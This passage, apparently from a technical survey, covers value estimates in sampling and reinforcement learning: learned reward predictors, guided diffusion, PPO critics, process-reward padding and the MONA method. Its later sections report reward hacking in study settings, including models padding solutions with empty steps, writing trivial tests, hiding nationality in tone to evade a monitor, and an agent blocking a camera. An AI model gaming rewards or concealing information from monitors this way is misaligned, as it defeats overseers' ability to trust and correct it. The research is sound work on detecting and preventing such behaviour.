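A common measure of a network's accuracy can be misleading even on suitable data. *LatticeSMC* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2026) studies a model that generates dances to music in four five-second chunks. Its sequential Monte Carlo sampler uses 32 particles, each a dance to the same piece of music, and can resample them after each chunk. One reward measures how closely each chunk resembles the one two places earlier, so it gives no information until the third chunk.

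To look further ahead, they trained a network to predict the reward still to come. Its predictions explained 90% of the variation in future reward on unseen dances with a mix of music. Yet sampling with the network gave an average reward of 0.871, compared with 0.924 without it. Generating 32 complete dances with no intermediate selection, then drawing one according to their final weights, gave 0.895, which was also better than using the network.

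This is because most of the variation in reward came from the music. Suppose two dances to one song will earn 0.90 and 0.92, and two dances to another song will earn 0.30 and 0.32. A network that swaps the predictions within each pair still explains more than 99% of the overall variation, because it correctly predicts higher rewards for the first song. But the sampler only compares dances set to the same song, and for these the network always predicts a higher reward for the worse dance.

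Wang and colleagues compared the network's predictions with estimates from 16 completions of each dance. Among dances to the same music, the correlation was −0.04 after the first chunk and 0.35 after the second, so the network's early rankings were close to random. The sampler still weighted them heavily because β was only 0.02. At that setting, the typical prediction error of about 0.09 on the reward scale multiplies or divides a dance's weight by 74. The sampler had only 32 particles to correct for such errors, so it often dropped the better dances too early.

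A network trained directly on differences within a set ranked the dances no better, with a correlation of 0.01, and the reward was 0.014 lower than without a network. Replacing the network with 16 completions of each dance raised the reward by 0.058 but took much more computation. With up to four completions per dance, using the same computation for extra particles worked better.

Intermediate scores can still help when they contain information about the candidates themselves. In a test with a text-to-music model, Wang and colleagues scored how well the music generated so far matched its prompt, which needed no trained predictor. Selecting with these scores gave a final match of 0.547, compared with 0.527 for drawing one of 32 complete pieces by its final weight. The first of four chunks already accounted for 47% of the variation in the final score.

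How strictly a search should select by score also depends on when the scores become informative. For the reward that compares chunks of a dance, keeping the best eight of 32 dances after each chunk gave a reward of 0.887. Choosing the best of 32 complete dances gave 0.901, and choosing the best after resampling only when the weights differed enough gave 0.947. Keeping only the best eight wastes much of the search because all dances have the same score after the first two chunks. For a reward that measures how well the dance follows the beat, every chunk is informative. Keeping only the best dance after each chunk gave the highest reward of any method, 0.473, but also the least diversity between runs.

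Wang and colleagues also checked properties that the sampler did not optimize. For dance, these stayed within the normal range of the base model. For music, diversity fell by up to 21%. This doesn't prove that the sampler went wrong, because the target is usually less diverse than the base model. Judging the sampler would require knowing how diverse the target is.

### Guided images from FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested one-sample guidance on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One prompt described a welder, and the reward was the brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere. Guidance removed the welder to brighten the circle. Another prompt described a fox in a sweater, and the reward measured how blue the image was. Guidance made the whole image so blue that the fox lost its orange colour. Damped guidance weakens the reward's influence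 while the outcome is still uncertain. With it, the welder remained, and the fox stayed orange while its sweater and the background turned blue.

A learned reward led to similar failures. Guidance by ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences, produced an image of an archaeologist without the brush the prompt asked for. Another prompt asked for a picture of a miner split into two scenes, but the guided image was not split.

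These are selected examples with four images per setting, so they don't show how often guidance fails. They also can't be used to distinguish errors in the value from flaws in the reward. Nobody can sample the exact target for FLUX.1, and even exact guidance might produce very blue foxes when a crude reward has a large weight.

Weaker guidance may also account for some of the improvement. For the welder and the fox, the undamped runs used reward scales of 100 and 50. The damped runs used a nominal scale of 100, but with the chosen setting the formula reduces this to 33 at the start and keeps it below 50 for about the first 90% of generation. The images also don't test the Gaussian formulas directly, because the program rescaled each push to a standard length before applying the reward scale and guided only a few of the 28 steps.

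Dandapanthula and Boffi report results for a prompt about a roadside diner with a neon sign. They used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether the sign clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". The table gives the average probability the model assigned to "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | Reward scale | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
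| Unguided | none | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| One completion | 100 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Eight completions | 50 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| One completion, damped | 100 before damping | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

One-sample guidance was meant to raise the score but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.63. This drop is a little more than twice its standard error and comes from a single prompt. A run with eight completions showed no such drop, but it also used half the reward scale, so the extra completions may not be the reason.

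Generating four unguided images and keeping the best gave a higher score than a single image from any of the guided methods. With 16 images to choose from, all four methods scored 0.90 or 0.91. Choosing among finished images uses the reward directly and needs no intermediate value, but each image takes a full run of the generator. The choice also relies on the same vision-language model that computes the score, so any mistakes the model makes about the sign would affect both.

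## Reinforcement learning runs with imperfect critics and step rewards

Unlike guidance, reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, so an error in a value estimate can still affect the model's outputs after training ends. Researchers call the generator the policy and the value estimate a critic. A critic usually predicts the mean reward of an unfinished output if the current policy completes it, so the correct prediction changes as the policy improves.

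A training program can subtract the critic's estimate from the reward an output earns, in which case the critic's errors cancel on average. If the program instead uses the estimate in place of future reward, the errors can change what the policy learns.

### The critic as a baseline

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy π after each action a in proportion to

∇ log π(a | s) · (G − b(s)).

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, G is the return that followed, and b(s) is the baseline, often the critic's estimate for s. Actions that turn out better than the baseline become more likely, and the others less likely. The baseline is the same for every action in a state, so the average of its contribution is

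Σ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) · b(s) = b(s) · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over the actions. A wrong baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged. A good one makes individual updates less noisy.

A bad baseline can still lead to the wrong policy, because learning depends on the individual updates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show this in *Beyond variance reduction* with two slot-machine arms that pay 1 and 0. They use natural policy gradient, which makes larger changes after rarely chosen actions. If p is the probability of choosing the better arm, b is the baseline and α is the step size, pulling the better arm changes its log-odds by α(1 − b)/p, and pulling the worse arm changes them by αb/(1 − p). The average change is α for any b. At p = 0.5 with the exact baseline of 0.5, both pulls change the log-odds by +α. With a baseline of −1, the changes are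 +4α and −2α, so pulling the worse arm makes the learner more likely to pull it again.

With this baseline, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse arm at three increasing step sizes. Chung and colleagues prove that such a learner may never pull the better arm again. They also give a three-armed example in which the least noisy baseline can lead to the wrong arm, while a noisier one always leads to the best. The noisier baseline lies between the two highest payoffs, so only the best arm's payoff exceeds it.

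As with low starting values in Q-learning, the best policy doesn't change, but the learner stops collecting the experience that would reveal it. Sampling every action often enough prevents this for any bounded baseline. An exact baseline also prevents it, since *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient then converges to the best policy. Ordinary policy gradient also converges in the two-armed case, but it may take a very long time.

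### The critic as a substitute for future reward

Waiting for the final reward makes updates noisy, because everything that happens after an action affects the return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reduce this noise by letting the critic stand in for part of the future. At each step they compute the Bellman error

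δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

and multiply the gradient by

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …,

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel and leave the real return minus V̂(s_t), so the critic is only a baseline. At λ = 0, the program uses one real reward and takes the critic's word for the rest.

Schulman and colleagues point out that δ_t is the shaped reward with V̂ as the potential, and that λ acts as an extra discount. When λ is below 1, the intermediate estimates no longer cancel. Rearranging the sum shows that Â_t equals the return in the shortened task of Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, with V̂ as the heuristic, minus V̂(s_t). A fixed, inaccurate critic can therefore make the wrong policy look best, however much data the program collects.

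On the four-edge graph, let V̂(A) = −5, V̂(B) = −1, V̂(S) = 0 and γ = 1. The step to A scores −6 + 2λ and the step to B scores −3 − 2λ, so the updates favour the correct route through A only if λ is above 0.75. If the critic keeps learning, each visit to A moves V̂(A) towards its true value of −3. The bias disappears once the estimates are right, but the policy may stop visiting A before then.

### A critic that started as a reward model

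The common setting λ = 0.95 gives a reward 100 tokens away a weight of only 0.006. In long solutions, the critic therefore largely determines how training treats the early tokens. Yuan, Yue and colleagues studied this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They started the critic as a copy of a reward model, which is common practice. Soon after training began, the solutions became much shorter and accuracy fell.

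A reward model learns to score finished answers, and this one gave low scores to unfinished ones. Yuan and colleagues found that early tokens therefore received advantages that were too high, and they attribute the shorter solutions to this bias. To see how this could happen in a simplified case, suppose the average reward is 0 whenever the model stops, but the critic gives every unfinished text −1. Stopping immediately has an advantage of 0 − (−1) = 1. Writing another 100 tokens leads to the same gain at the end, but at λ = 0.95 that gain adds only about 0.006 to the current token's advantage, so training favours stopping. At λ = 1 both choices have an advantage of 1, so the critic's error no longer favours stopping.

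To fix this, they first train the critic on the final rewards of the policy's solutions, without changing the policy. They then train both, using λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy. The table gives accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a context of about 8,000 tokens. GRPO uses no critic and compares several answers to the same prompt.

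| Method | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic copied from reward model | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| PPO, pretrained critic | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| PPO, pretrained critic | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| PPO, pretrained critic | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| PPO, pretrained critic | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | none | 35.8% |

With a context twice as long, the full method reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. (The rise from 5.6 to 49.0 reported in the paper's introduction compares results from different context lengths.)

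The unbiased setting, λ = 1, scored 12 points lower than λ = 0.99. With limited training, the small bias at 0.99 did less harm than the extra noise at 1. Yuan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary critic adds no bias at any λ, but their derivation removes the baseline and leaves the critic's estimates in the later returns. Their claim contradicts the analysis by Schulman and colleagues.

The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of using λ = 1 for the critic. The run labelled as lacking separate λ values has the same AIME score as the run with λ = 1 for the policy, so it probably used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. A run with a pretrained critic and λ = 0.95 for both would have been a more useful comparison.

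### Critics in newer runs

Later work supports pretraining the critic, but results differ on how much it solves. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a short pretraining phase improved an image generator's final scores. In *Le Critique* (2026), critics pretrained for only 20 steps could outperform an average-reward baseline when given useful information that the policy lacked. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) used both pretraining and λ = 1 for the critic and found that they were not enough to learn good values.

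The largest of these runs are in *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which trains models with 1.5 billion to 397 billion parameters. It pretrains the critic on solutions from several policies of different strengths, because a single starting policy produces few long, correct solutions. For a solution of T tokens, it sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(1.5T), so the final reward keeps about half its weight at the first token, whatever the solution's length.

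On the 397-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 87.3 over five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for a modern version of GRPO. On the 35-billion-parameter model, with one answer per prompt, it averaged 80.9, while two methods without a critic reached 70.4 and 67.4 before declining. The 35-billion-parameter runs also used the critic to choose training prompts of medium difficulty, which probably contributed to the gap. The 397-billion-parameter run sampled prompts uniformly, so it is better evidence for the critic's usefulness as a training signal. On one small model, a method without a critic did slightly better.

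In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the instability of long training runs to the policy updates. When they made 2 to 16 updates per batch of solutions, the policy became either almost deterministic or increasingly random. With one update per batch, training stayed stable for hundreds of steps. This is compatible with the findings of Yuan and colleagues, because the stable runs used λ = 1. That setting removes the bias the critic introduces, so the size and noise of the updates would be the main remaining problem.

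### The same critic as baseline and reward

Li and colleagues also used one frozen critic as both the reward and the baseline. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with verified answers, then froze its critic and continued training with the critic's score of each solution as the only reward. With λ = 1, the critic's errors in the baseline cancelled on average, but those in the reward became part of the objective.

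The critic tended to give shorter solutions higher scores. When answers to the same problem were all correct or all wrong, the correlation between length and score was −0.43. A policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning. More training would not have corrected this, because short answers earned more of the reward the program used.

They then subtracted the average effect of length and turned the score into a yes-or-no reward. On the 512 solutions used to set the threshold, this reward agreed with the true result 93.4% of the time. Policies trained on it matched ordinary PPO with verified answers. Without the yes-or-no step, accuracy rose above that of PPO and then fell back. A cutoff removes the incentive to raise the score of an answer that already passes, but a wrong answer that passes still earns full reward. The runs lasted just over 300 steps, and policies might find more such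 answers with longer training. The method also depends on the earlier stage, which used about 560,000 verified solutions.

### Adding step scores to the reward

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. A model trained to maximize the sum of these scores can learn to add steps instead of reasoning better. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) reports an early example, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with PPO. Rewarding only correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. When the step scores were added to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The model had learned to write many short, empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. Most steps have positive scores, so the extra steps increased the total reward.

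Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. One caps the scores so that no step's reward is above zero. The other, called Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the score of the next step. From any step onwards, these differences add up to that step's score, so adding more steps doesn't increase the total reward.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee. Shaping rewards from a step onward add up to a term that depends only on the state before the step, which is the same for all possible next steps, whereas Delta's rewards add up to the score of the chosen step. The experiments gave step scores a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5. If a step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer half the time, its expected return is 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4. A step that scores 0.4 and succeeds 55% of the time has an expected return of 0.4 + 2.75 = 3.15, so training favours the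 step that is less likely to succeed.

In practice the distortion seems to have been small. Rewarding correct answers alone gave 30.6% accuracy, compared with 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both repairs. On five other models, using both repairs usually raised accuracy by less than one percentage point when the model always chose its most likely token.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum, so a solution's value is the score of its worst step. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 39.5 on five benchmarks. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25 of the run, and the average had fallen to about 30 by step 80. With the minimum, the average reached 49.3 without any verified answers, compared with 48.3 for training on verified answers alone.

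Suppose a solution has two planning steps that score 0.9 each and a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. The sum is 1.3 and the minimum is −0.5. Three more planning steps with the same score raise the sum to 4.0 but leave the minimum unchanged, so rewarding the minimum removes the incentive to pad. But leaving out the calculation raises the sum to 1.8 and the minimum to 0.9, so rewarding the minimum still encourages a model to avoid risky steps.

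In the longer runs, the model trained only on step scores began to give empty or irrelevant answers, such as "Thank you," around training step 270. The process reward model gave these answers high scores because it scored each step without information about whether more steps would follow. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average score to 53.3. Almost all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, the average was 46.0 with the verified answers and 45.4 without them.

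Other ways to combine step scores create other incentives. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that solutions kept gaining steps when the reward included the average step score. When another method divided the step rewards by the number of steps, solutions shrank to a single step.

### Changed objectives and failed runs

Low accuracy at the end of training can mean that the policy learned the wrong objective or failed to learn the right one. The reward used in training often shows which happened. Around step 270 in the run by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, the total from the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy was getting better at maximizing the step scores, so more training would have made the answers worse.

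In another of their runs, rewards and accuracy collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive solutions had begun to pass the answer check four steps earlier, and the updates quickly spread the repetition to other answers. The policy scored badly even on the reward it was trained on, which suggests unstable learning. PPO's collapse in Yuan and colleagues' experiments was also a failure to learn the intended objective, since the reward for correct answers never changed and pretraining the critic prevented the collapse.

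This test has limits when the critic's estimates replace future reward. A frozen, biased critic with λ below 1 can keep pushing the policy towards lower real reward, and the resulting decline may look like instability. Training the critic further on real outcomes would help distinguish critic bias from instability.

Stopping early can also hide or create differences. Yuan and colleagues' policy trained with λ = 1 might have caught up with more training, since the critic doesn't bias its updates. Conversely, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, as Shen and colleagues do for their 35-billion-parameter model. This is reasonable for someone who plans to stop there, but the score doesn't show how the policy would change with more training.

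### Replacing outcomes on purpose

So far, the final outcome has been the standard for judging the estimates. If the outcome reward is itself flawed, a designer may want the estimates to override it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this for reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject. They train each action only on

immediate reward + approval,

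where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps have no influence on the action. This is close to the shortened task at λ = 0, but here the designer wants the judgement to determine the final behaviour.

MONA targets hacks that need several steps, such as weakening a test now in order to pass it later. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, but not for covering the task well. Suppose simple and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code then passes all of the simple tests but only half of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total rewards, 1.9 and 1.4, so it favours simple tests. MONA uses only the reward for the tests themselves, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it favours neither.

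Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training led to trivial tests, high measured reward and code that did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. With the same rewards at each step, MONA earned less measured reward but produced better code.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it correctly only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and its decisions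 were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

The monitor contributed little. In one run, the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

The third test used a small grid where an agent pushes a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second block and earn the reward twice. Agents that planned only one step ahead and received accurate approval pushed in one block, as intended. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but at some horizons they still performed well without blocking the camera.

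These environments are small, and the experimenters designed each one to contain a hack. The results show that MONA can remove the incentive for a known kind of hack, but not how much it would reduce performance on realistic tasks. Some loss is likely, because an agent can't learn a good plan from later rewards if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to expert Go players and turned out to be brilliant. They therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks within a single step, such as code that returns the answers expected by the tests.

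The agent never learns from later outcomes, so mistakes in the approval last until the overseer stops making them. Basing approval on real outcomes would correct these mistakes, but it can bring the hacks back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by the decision a frozen copy of the model would make from it. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because the tone affected the frozen copy's decisions.
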